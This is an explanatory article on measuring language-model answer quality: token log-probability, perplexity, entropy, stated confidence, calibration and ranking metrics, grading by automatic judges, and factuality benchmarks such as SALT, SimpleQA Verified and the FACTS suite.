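# Measuring the quality of language model output beyond confidence and log-probability

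## What log-probability and confidence are, and how a quality measure is tested

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers read fluently whether they are right or wrong, and checking each one by hand takes time, so people look for a number that separates good answers from bad ones. Two readily available numbers are the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote and the confidence figure it generates when asked how sure it is. Software developers use both to decide which answers to show, which to pass to a human reviewer and which to discard. Researchers have also proposed measures that check statements against known facts, compare several answers to the same question, look for dissenting views that an answer leaves out,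 or trace claims to their sources. All of these measures, including the two simple numbers, need testing before anyone relies on them.

### From token probabilities to a score

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that starts with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities and gives "the" 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

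A whole answer works the same way: its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products soon become too small to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add:

log p(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

where T is the number of tokens. This sum is the log-probability of the answer. It is never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more probable the text. For "all the" it is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, in natural logarithms. Dividing the sum by T gives the average per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure at each token as about a coin toss.

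These formulas can disagree, for example when comparing a 3-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 with a 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9.

| Formula | Short answer | Long answer | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.08 | −2.11 | short, barely |
| Average per token | −0.69 | −0.11 | long, by far |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.11 | long, by far |

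The answers are the same in each row. The sum puts the short one ahead because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a bias against long answers. Averaging corrects this only partly. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares the probabilities of paired sentences, reports that the average introduces its own bias, which depends on how the vocabulary splits words into tokens. In some pairs the grammatical sentence is longer, and averaging can then make a model appear to prefer correct grammar when the difference in score comes only from length. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using raw probabilities for short answers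 and length-adjusted ones for long answers.

Log-probability describes only the token the model wrote, while token entropy covers all the possible tokens at that step. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over those tokens, and it is high when the probability is spread out. For the four candidates after "So long and thanks for", it is 1.21, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. If "all" had a probability of 0.97 and the other three had 0.01 each, it would be 0.17.

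Stated confidence needs no access to any of this, because the user asks the model for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on multiple-choice questions, each ending with a request for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100. P(True) falls between computed and stated confidence. The model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct, and the score is the probability of the token "True". *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) includes P(True) among the roughly thirty signals it compares. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can do well on either computed or stated confidence and badly on the other, so any test has to name the one it uses.

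Customers of some leading commercial models may be able to get a model's stated confidence but not its log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how to obtain the log-probability of each output token, along with up to five likely alternatives, but according to the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for programmers, GPT-6 and later models no longer support the option. A developer on Google's forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

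### What "quality" can mean

Suppose someone asks who invented the telephone and the model answers that Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876. The answer is true, but it is incomplete if the reader wanted the history, because Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci worked on similar devices. It also cites no source and leaves out that people still dispute who deserves the credit. A long, well-sourced paragraph about telephone exchanges would be irrelevant. Truth, completeness, relevance, support from sources and fairness to disagreement are separate qualities. An answer can have some without the others, and a sentence can be probable without having any of them.

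Some measures of quality compare the model's output with a reference answer, meaning one that people have accepted as right, or with relevant documents. Label-free signals need neither, so they work on questions that nobody has answered yet. They include log-probability, perplexity, entropy, stated confidence, and the amount by which repeated answers to one question differ. However, testing whether a label-free signal indicates quality requires questions with known answers. The usual test is to collect a set of questions, have a model answer them, label each answer right or wrong, and compare the labels with the signal.

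### The yardsticks

Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of correct answers. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of answers in it:

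ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If all 100 answers go in one bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04. It drops because the model's underconfidence in the second group partly offsets its overconfidence in the first. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify.

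Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that the models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of nine points. Developers rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

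A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes this model more. It scores 0.21, where 0 is perfect. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is very weak, because it and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals.

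AUROC measures only how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding the same amount to every confidence would not change the AUROC, so a badly calibrated signal can still have a high one. The model that always states 70% gets 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

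When graders award marks on a scale, rank correlation replaces AUROC. It compares two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If a signal ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a grader ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, Spearman's correlation, the usual version, is 0.8.

The test closest to actual use is to remove the least trusted answers and measure the error rate among the rest. Suppose 3 of 10 answers are wrong, and the two with the lowest confidence are removed. If both were wrong, the error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. Removing two at random would on average leave it at 30%. Vashurin and colleagues repeat this for every possible cut-off and summarize the resulting curve as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for the best possible ordering and 0 for a random one.

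### Who decides what is right

All of these tests depend on labels, which a person or a program has to supply. For a sum or a multiple-choice question, software can check whether the answer matches the reference exactly. Free text is harder to grade. Older grading methods count the words an answer shares with the reference, so they give "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" nearly the same score.

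An entailment test instead checks whether text A implies text B. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911" implies "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", but not the reverse, so the direction of the test matters. A model built for the task reports whether A implies B, contradicts B, or does neither. A more general method is an automatic judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, with instructions to grade the answer.

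Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and compared several graders with those labels. Automatic judges and AlignScore, a model trained to compare two texts, came closest to the human labels. Word-overlap graders did poorly, and their errors were systematic because a common variant favours short answers. Log-probability also favours short answers, and a signal that shares a grader's bias looks better than it is. In this study, answer length alone, used as a measure of doubt, competed well with real signals under word-overlap grading but came last under the automatic judges.

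Random mistakes in the labels, by contrast, pull every signal's AUROC toward 0.50, the score for guessing. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a share p of the labels is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A is measured as A × (1 − 2p) + p. With 10% wrong labels, a perfect signal scores 0.90 and a signal worth 0.80 scores 0.74. The best signals lose the most, so the differences between signals shrink, but their order is preserved only if the mistakes are random. The paper also shows how much a careless or self-interested tester can change the results by choosing the grader. A signal that ranks answers by their least probable token was among the top three in one case in eight under the reference grading, but in half the cases under the grader that favored it most. The paper recommends averaging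 the results over several automatic judges. Using four judges roughly halved the spread, though averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make.

### Long answers, and a benchmark with exact labels

Length causes problems even when a score is averaged over tokens instead of summed. In the comparison by Vashurin and colleagues, the prediction rejection ratio of plain sequence probability falls from 0.71 for answers of one or two characters to 0.26 for answers longer than 210 characters. The ratio for perplexity, which averages over tokens, falls by just as much. Part of the drop may come from the tasks, because the short answers include multiple-choice letters and the long ones include worked arithmetic. Still, a single score for a long text has to cover both right and wrong statements, and the labels for those statements usually come from a judge that can make mistakes.

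*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark that needs no judge because each task has a single correct long answer, known in advance. Models multiply matrices, translate DNA strands by a fixed rule, deduce truth values from logical formulas, predict what a Python function returns, or list every word of some category in a passage. Software splits the answer into its smallest meaningful items, such as one entry of a matrix, and compares each with the reference item in the same position. If the correct entry is 135, both 13 and −135 count as wrong. The six main tasks contain 1,748 prompts and 54,797 items, and the paper evaluates more than 50 models.

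How well confidence separates right from wrong depends heavily on the size of the unit being judged. It did clearly better on whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than on single items. The result also depends on which items are compared. When items from all answers are pooled, a signal can score well just by separating easy prompts from hard ones. Within a single answer, where a reader would want help finding the mistake, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7.

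On SALT, the plain sum of log-probabilities was best at sorting right from wrong, even though it favors shorter text. This makes sense because a line counts as right only if everything in it is right, and a longer line has more chances to go wrong. The highest single token probability in the unit was the best calibrated after rescaling, by a small margin. Signals computed from token probabilities beat stated confidence at both sorting and calibration. Models that reason step by step before answering were more accurate, but their confidence sorted right from wrong less well.

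Errors in long answers also cluster. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Amit and colleagues tested whether the earlier errors caused the later ones by altering items in the models' own DNA answers and letting the models continue. Corrupting correct items lowered later accuracy more than fixing wrong ones raised it.

SALT's exact labels have limitations. SALT compares items by position, so one omission shifts everything after it, and later items then match the reference only by luck, which no confidence score could predict. Precision, the share of written items that match, rose when the researchers realigned the sequences, most of all in the logic task. They kept the strict version because, they argued, a correct value in the wrong place is often as harmful as a wrong one. The tasks are also far from what most people ask of a chatbot.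 The researchers ranked the confidence formulas by AUROC on SALT's lines and on two other benchmarks. The SALT ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

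## Why a probable or confident answer can be a bad one

A language model can give a low probability to a right answer and a high probability to a wrong one. Researchers have good evidence for four causes: most answers can be worded in several ways, training rewards typical text whether or not it is true, models make some of their mistakes with high certainty, and the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot changes the probabilities.

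### One answer, many wordings

Suppose a model has six possible replies to a question. Five are phrasings of the right answer, with a probability of 0.15 each, and the sixth is a wrong answer with a probability of 0.25. The right answer has a total probability of 0.75, but software that picks the reply with the highest log-probability will choose the wrong one. One remedy is to group replies by meaning and add up the probabilities within each group, which is the idea behind semantic entropy.

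The same thing happens at single tokens. In *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had Whisper, a speech model, translate a Vietnamese sentence about elephants and giraffes into English. After "Some animals", most of the probability was split between a comma, "like" and "such as". All three were good continuations, so the low probability of each did not indicate an error. Later in the sentence, Whisper wrote "raccoons" instead of "giraffes". There the probability was low because no token was much more likely than the others. The chosen token's probability was similar in both places. When Whisper transcribed speech, a task with one right text, most of its chosen tokens had probabilities close to 1.

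Dinh and Niehues propose a correction called BoostedProb. It sorts the tokens at each step from most to least probable and looks for the last large drop between neighbours. A drop is large if

pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁ > max(0.3 × pᵢ, 0.005)

The tokens above the last large drop form the dominant group. If the chosen token belongs to this group, its score is the total probability of the group. Otherwise, its score is its own probability. The answer's score is the average of its token scores.

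Suppose the comma has a probability of 0.35, "like" 0.30 and "such" 0.25, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.10, none with more than 0.005. Going from the most probable token to the least, the first two drops are 0.05 each, which is less than 30% of 0.35 or of 0.30. The third drop is at least 0.245, which is large, so the dominant group has three tokens. The score is their total probability, 0.90, whichever of them the model picks.

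Dinh and Niehues tested the method with Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's but compares the values themselves instead of their order. In their preprint, the average correlation with quality across 16 combinations of model and test set rises from 0.092 for plain probability to 0.286 for the method, a gain of 0.194. The published version repeats the 0.194, but its table has three more combinations and averages of 0.083 and 0.268, a gain of 0.185. Token entropy alone averages 0.208, so about two thirds of the 0.185 gain comes from using all the candidate tokens instead of only the chosen one.

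The gain also varies widely between tasks. In the published table, the mean gain is about 0.25 on the ten translation tests and about 0.11 on the nine tests of summaries and question answering. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the comparison, the gain was 0.08 on university exam questions and less than 0.01 on summaries and school mathematics. The labels may be part of the problem. For summaries and questions, the quality label was itself the probability that another language model, BART, gave the text, and Dinh and Niehues doubt that it is good enough to rank the methods. They also found that BoostedProb did worse than plain probability for very weak models, and they expect no benefit on multiple-choice questions, where only one token can be right.

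In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) apply a similar idea to whole answers. They generate the model's top 100 answers and compute one of two scores. The first is the probability of the top answer divided by that of the k-th, with k tuned for each task. The second, tail thinness, rescales the 100 probabilities to sum to 1 and then adds up their squares. It is 1 if a single answer has all the probability, 0.25 if four answers share it equally, and 0.01 if all 100 do. A model that divides its probability among four good translations therefore scores much higher than one that spreads it evenly over good and bad ones.

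When BART translated between German and English, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.65 with quality, compared with 0.03 for the average token probability. With Flan-T5, another small model, the average had the stronger correlation, at 0.37 compared with 0.21 for the ratio. Flores and colleagues report only absolute values, so readers can't tell whether any of the correlations were negative. They also found translations from Filipino that scored as confident but got key terms wrong. Neither formula can detect a mistake that appears in all the leading answers.

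### Typical text and true text

The first stage of training, called pretraining, minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in text people have written. Imagine 100 documents that mention the date of some event, of which 70 repeat a popular mistake and 30 have the right date. If the model gives the mistake a probability of p and the right date 1 − p, the average loss is

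−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p, the probability the model assigns to the wrong date, is 0.7. A model that gave the right date a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.64, so training would push it back toward the mistake.

A model's probabilities can mislead even if every document it was trained on is true, because people tend to leave out what is obvious. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green. The likely reason is that people seldom mention the color of a yellow banana, and more text of the same kind would not remove the bias.

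Wagner and Abend discuss earlier research which found that the most probable continuation of a text is often low in quality and carries much less information than ordinary human writing. For example, a model's most probable sentence about a historical event may be true but tell the reader almost nothing.

### Certain and wrong

Many methods for catching errors assume that a model is unsure when it is about to make one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models make confidently. They first collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked, so that ignorance could not explain a later mistake. They then asked the same questions in new contexts. In one, the question follows a message written as if by a child who needs help with a school project. In another, it is part of a story about two students, one of whom only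 has to pass a test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The models now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters did no better than the 9-billion version.

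These errors do not look like random noise, because the child setting and the Alice and Bob setting share more of them than chance would produce. On one question set, 27% of the certain errors Llama made in either setting occurred in both. Equally large random selections of errors overlapped by less than 4%.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had stored the right answers. It used steering, which shifts the numbers inside a model during computation in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering can only help if the model has stored the fact. It removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and less than 8% on questions it could not. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite stored knowledge were also made with certainty. Several existing methods for reducing errors did well on average but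 failed more often on these cases.

These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, on questions the researchers selected and with prompts they picked for producing mistakes, so they don't estimate how often a chatbot user meets a confident error. *HACK* also counts any answer that differs from the dataset's reference as wrong, so a few of the confident errors may be correct answers in another form. But a filter that sends only low-confidence answers to a reviewer would miss all the real confident errors.

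### What post-training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of helpful answers, and then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks prefer. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), an early and often cited source, found that this post-training makes calibration worse. Simhi and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models in 2025. In the child setting, about 20% of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of 0.9 or more. Results for Llama and Gemma were similar.

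More recent evidence appears to point the other way. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that more probable answers were more often correct in nearly all their tests of post-trained models, but results for pretrained models were more mixed. This surprised them because researchers usually consider pretrained models better calibrated. Their results are compatible with that view, since they measured a correlation, and post-training can make calibration worse without changing how the answers rank by probability.

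Post-training raises confidence because a reward for correct answers favors a model that always gives its best guess, with a probability close to 1, even when that guess is weak. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, guessing heads on every toss is right 60% of the time. Guessing heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

### Probabilities of text and probabilities of events

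Wagner and Abend also use the coin as their main example in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse: how often a text would continue with "heads", how often a good guesser should answer "heads", and how likely the coin is to land heads. The first might be 0.7 if writers tend to mention heads. The third is 0.6, so a good guesser should always answer "heads", which makes the second 1. A token probability can reflect either of the first two, depending on the training and the prompt, but a user who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the third.

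The token probability equals the chance of the event only if the text comes from a writer who has correct beliefs about the odds and names each outcome exactly as often as it is likely. Popular mistakes make the beliefs wrong, and reporting bias or any reward for accuracy makes the writer name some outcomes too often. Somebody also has to decide which strings count as the same event, and it is unclear how to classify a reply such as "probably heads".

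In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts with known odds, such as a request to roll a six-sided die. Every response was valid, but the token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds. If a model answers "four" with a probability of 0.9, that probability is not evidence of how the die will land.

Wagner and Abend conclude that many papers on "overconfident" chatbots rest on a category error. These papers compare the probability of generating an answer with the rate of correct answers, but nothing in the training makes the two equal. Wagner and Abend recommend second-order prediction, in which the model writes the probabilities as part of its answer, for example "heads 60%, tails 40%". The most accurate reply is then the model's honest estimate, so rewarding accuracy no longer pushes the number toward 1. The abstract that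 ICML lists under the title *Position* calls this the only theoretically sound method, but the preprint dated May 2026 also allows for a separately trained estimator.

Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models write down today are often badly calibrated, but argue that better training can fix this, whereas fixing the token probabilities would require different data or a different training objective. Their argument about what a token probability means is convincing, but it does not rule out that token probabilities are useful. Post-training usually penalizes moving too far from the pretrained model, so some of the original spread between answers can survive, and probabilities on the wrong scale can still rank answers usefully.

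### When more probable answers are more often right

Zenn and Geiping's study is the most detailed recent test of that possibility. It covers 14 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and uses up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks are MATH500 (mathematics problems), GPQA and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (programming tasks) and IFEval (instruction following).

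The study also varies the decoding method, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text. Four of the eight methods work token by token. Low-temperature sampling makes probable tokens more probable, and top-k, top-p and epsilon sampling exclude improbable tokens in different ways. The other four favor whole answers with a high probability. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, and best-of-N generates N answers and returns the most probable. Two more recent methods, scalable power sampling and power-SMC, raise the probability of each answer to a power, rescale, and sample from the result.

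Zenn and Geiping compare probability with correctness on four levels.

| Level | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question | Usually positive, strongest on MATH500 |
| Within a method | A setting of the decoding method | Answers become more probable, but accuracy falls about as often as it rises |
| Across methods | The decoding method | No method reliably beats low-temperature sampling |
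| Within a question | Repeated answers to one prompt | Centred on zero, positive on average only for MATH500 |

The first result can overstate how well log-probability predicts whether a single answer is correct. Zenn and Geiping sort the answers into ten equal bins by log-probability and correlate the bins' averages, which removes most of the noise. For one model on MATH500, the correlation is nearly perfect. But if accuracy rose in even steps from 50% in the lowest bin to 59% in the highest, the correlation between bins could be 1, while the AUROC for single answers would be only about 0.53. In the appendix, they repeat the analysis without bins and find the same pattern with weaker correlations. Dividing log-probability by length made little difference to the ranking.

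IFEval was the clear exception. Pretrained models followed its instructions less often when their answers were more probable, and this negative correlation was often strong. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models had seen few examples of instructions, or that they could not distinguish a likely continuation from one that also obeys the prompt. On an ordinary web page, a request for a three-paragraph letter may be followed by another request, so a second request is a probable continuation even though it is useless as an answer. After post-training, the correlation became positive but small.

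The first and last rows of the table can both be true for the same reason as on SALT, where pooling raised the scores of signals that only separated easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose a model answers an easy question five times, with log-probabilities of −4, −5, −6, −7 and −8, and only the middle answer is wrong. It answers a hard question five times, with log-probabilities from −14 to −18, and only the middle answer is right. Within each question, log-probability is no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. When the ten answers are pooled, the right answer has the higher log-probability in 20 of the 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.8. The pooled score is higher because log-probability separates the easy question from the hard one, which doesn't help anyone choose among five answers to the same question.

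Changing the decoding method does not make a question any easier, so it depends on the comparison within a question. For the power methods, Zenn and Geiping give a formula that makes the connection exact. If α is the power, then

change in accuracy as α rises = Cov(correctness, log p)

where the covariance is taken over the possible answers to one prompt. It is positive if right answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, and accuracy rises only then. The example with six replies shows how it can be negative. Drawn at their original probabilities, the replies are right 75% of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them reduces this to 64%, and raising them to the fourth power reduces it to 39%, because the single wrong reply gains on each of the five right ones.

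The same weakness affects voting, a common way to improve accuracy by generating several answers and taking the most frequent. With low-temperature sampling, weighting each vote by its probability often did worse than counting the votes equally. Probability was also most informative where the model was already accurate. Across all the tests, the correlation between accuracy and how well probability predicted correctness within a dataset was 0.66 for pretrained models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. A developer who trains a model on its own most probable answers would therefore get the least reliable guidance on the tasks where the model most needs to improve.

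These experiments do not show how the large reasoning models of late 2026 behave. Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens and switched off the step-by-step "thinking" mode in their main tests. When they switched it on, the Qwen3 models often reached the limit before answering.

### Where confidence works

Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of wording, because each answer is a single letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each model had to choose a letter and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

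Stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones for most of the nine models. Every model typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability of the answer letter was a better guide for all nine, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87. It was also better on exam questions in French and Chinese, although two small models scored below 0.60 on the questions from mainland China. The perplexity of the whole reply was a worse guide than the probability of the letter, probably because it also covers the fixed wording around the answer.

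GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, answered 89% of the questions correctly. At the best cut-off for the probability of the answer letter, 98% of the answers above the cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. The published rates imply that about 72% of the answers lie above the cut-off. A doctor who checked only the other 28% would see roughly 87% of the mistakes, and 2% of the unchecked answers would be wrong, compared with 11% of all answers. These figures are a little optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same questions they used to test it. The cut-off also rounds to 100%, so the useful differences are between probabilities that most people would read as certainty.

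Bentegeac and colleagues found, like Zenn and Geiping, that the signal was better in more accurate models. But a signal that ordered answers well was not always well calibrated. The calibration error was below 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and above 40 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model. In some of the larger models, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the letter's probability. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study that also found stated probabilities better calibrated. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for deciding which answers to check first, but choosing a figure to show to users requires testing both.

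Token probabilities also require little extra computation. The model already produces them when it answers, so using them requires no second answer and no other model. BoostedProb additionally needs only the probabilities of the other candidate tokens. Flores and colleagues' scores need up to 100 candidate answers, and other signals need repeated sampling. For a large batch of similar short questions with one right answer each, sorting by token probability is a sensible first step. The medical study does not support relying on it as much for long written advice, where the decision is spread over many tokens.

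### What users can still obtain

Some providers withhold log-probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with published parameters) can still read every token probability.

Users of closed models can still use the model's stated confidence, and they can estimate token probabilities by sampling. If a model answers "B" in 12 of 20 attempts, its probability of answering "B" is about 0.6. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.11 for 20 attempts and 0.05 for 100. Samples this small cannot distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, which matters because the best cut-offs in the medical study were often that high. Sampling works for letters, numbers and names, but two long answers are almost never identical, so users cannot estimate their exact probabilities this way and have to compare meanings instead.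 If the model is highly certain of a wrong answer, that answer will usually appear in most of the samples.

Another option is to give the finished text to a second model, one with open weights, and use the probability it assigns to each token. Dinh and Niehues tested this on Chinese-to-English translations that people had graded. Averaged over two scoring models and two translation systems, the correlation with the human grades was 0.18 for plain probability and 0.24 for BoostedProb. A model trained on human ratings of translations reached 0.39, but such ratings are expensive to collect and seldom exist for other tasks.

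## Scoring factual accuracy against known answers

The most direct way to measure whether a model's answers are true is to ask it questions that have reference answers and count how many it gets right. One widely used test is OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024). For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (the reference answer is Michio Sugeno). An automatic judge compares each reply with the reference and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that gives the right name but adds a wrong one is graded incorrect, and if the model replies that it doesn't know, the grade is not attempted.

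Even simple questions are hard to label. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer, a second person answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the kept questions. Some of the answers marked as mismatches were due to mistakes by that person or the judge, but 2.8% of the 1,000 questions had real faults. For example, two well-known websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

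### Repairing a question set

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found further problems with the set and cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions asking when towns in Colombia were founded and dates making up a third of the answers. The researchers allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped 809 questions whose sources restrict AI companies' web crawlers. They then balanced the answer types and topics, which left 1,218 questions before further cuts brought the total to 1,000.

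Next they compared the reference answers with the cited pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. They removed another 145 questions, or 12%, that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. That is about four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. Part of the difference probably arises because, at several steps, the researchers preferred questions that three leading models had all missed. Questions with wrong reference answers are more likely to meet that criterion, since correct answers to them are marked wrong.

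They also changed the grading. The old instructions made the judge too strict about numbers, so the new numerical reference answers include an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A reply that lists several guesses counts as not attempted unless it settles on one.

SimpleQA's main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Removing the conflicting questions and adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then discarded 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original set. The two sets are about equally hard only because removing easy questions offset the effect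 of the repairs.

With web search, models get nearly everything in SimpleQA Verified right, so it measures only what they can recall from memory.

### Four kinds of factual question

Many people use chatbots that search the web, read documents or look at pictures. In December 2025, Google released a suite that also tests these uses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's four parts and averages their scores with equal weights. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score at launch, 68.8%.

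| Where the facts come from | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 76.4 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 30.6 |
| Web search | 83.8 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| An image, plus memory | 46.1 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| A supplied document | 69.0 | 69.6 | 54.7 | 62.1 |
| Average | 68.8 | 61.8 | 53.6 | 51.3 |

The average hides large differences in the individual test scores. These four models are 46 points apart on the memory test but only 11 on the search test. Grok 4 has a higher average than Claude 4.5 Opus, but without the memory test Claude would be ahead, 58 to 52. The individual scores are therefore more useful to someone choosing a model for a product that always searches the web.

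The memory questions cover things many users have wanted to know, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia has to support each answer, and three people checked each question. In the search test, every model uses the same search engine, and many questions require more than one step. For instance, a question about John Lennon's birthplace might become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse.

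In the document test, a model writes a long response based only on a text of up to 32,000 tokens. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. The judges also fail any response that does not properly address the request, because otherwise a model could score well by being evasive. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply "The company faced challenges" would be hard to mark as inaccurate but would not explain the fall.

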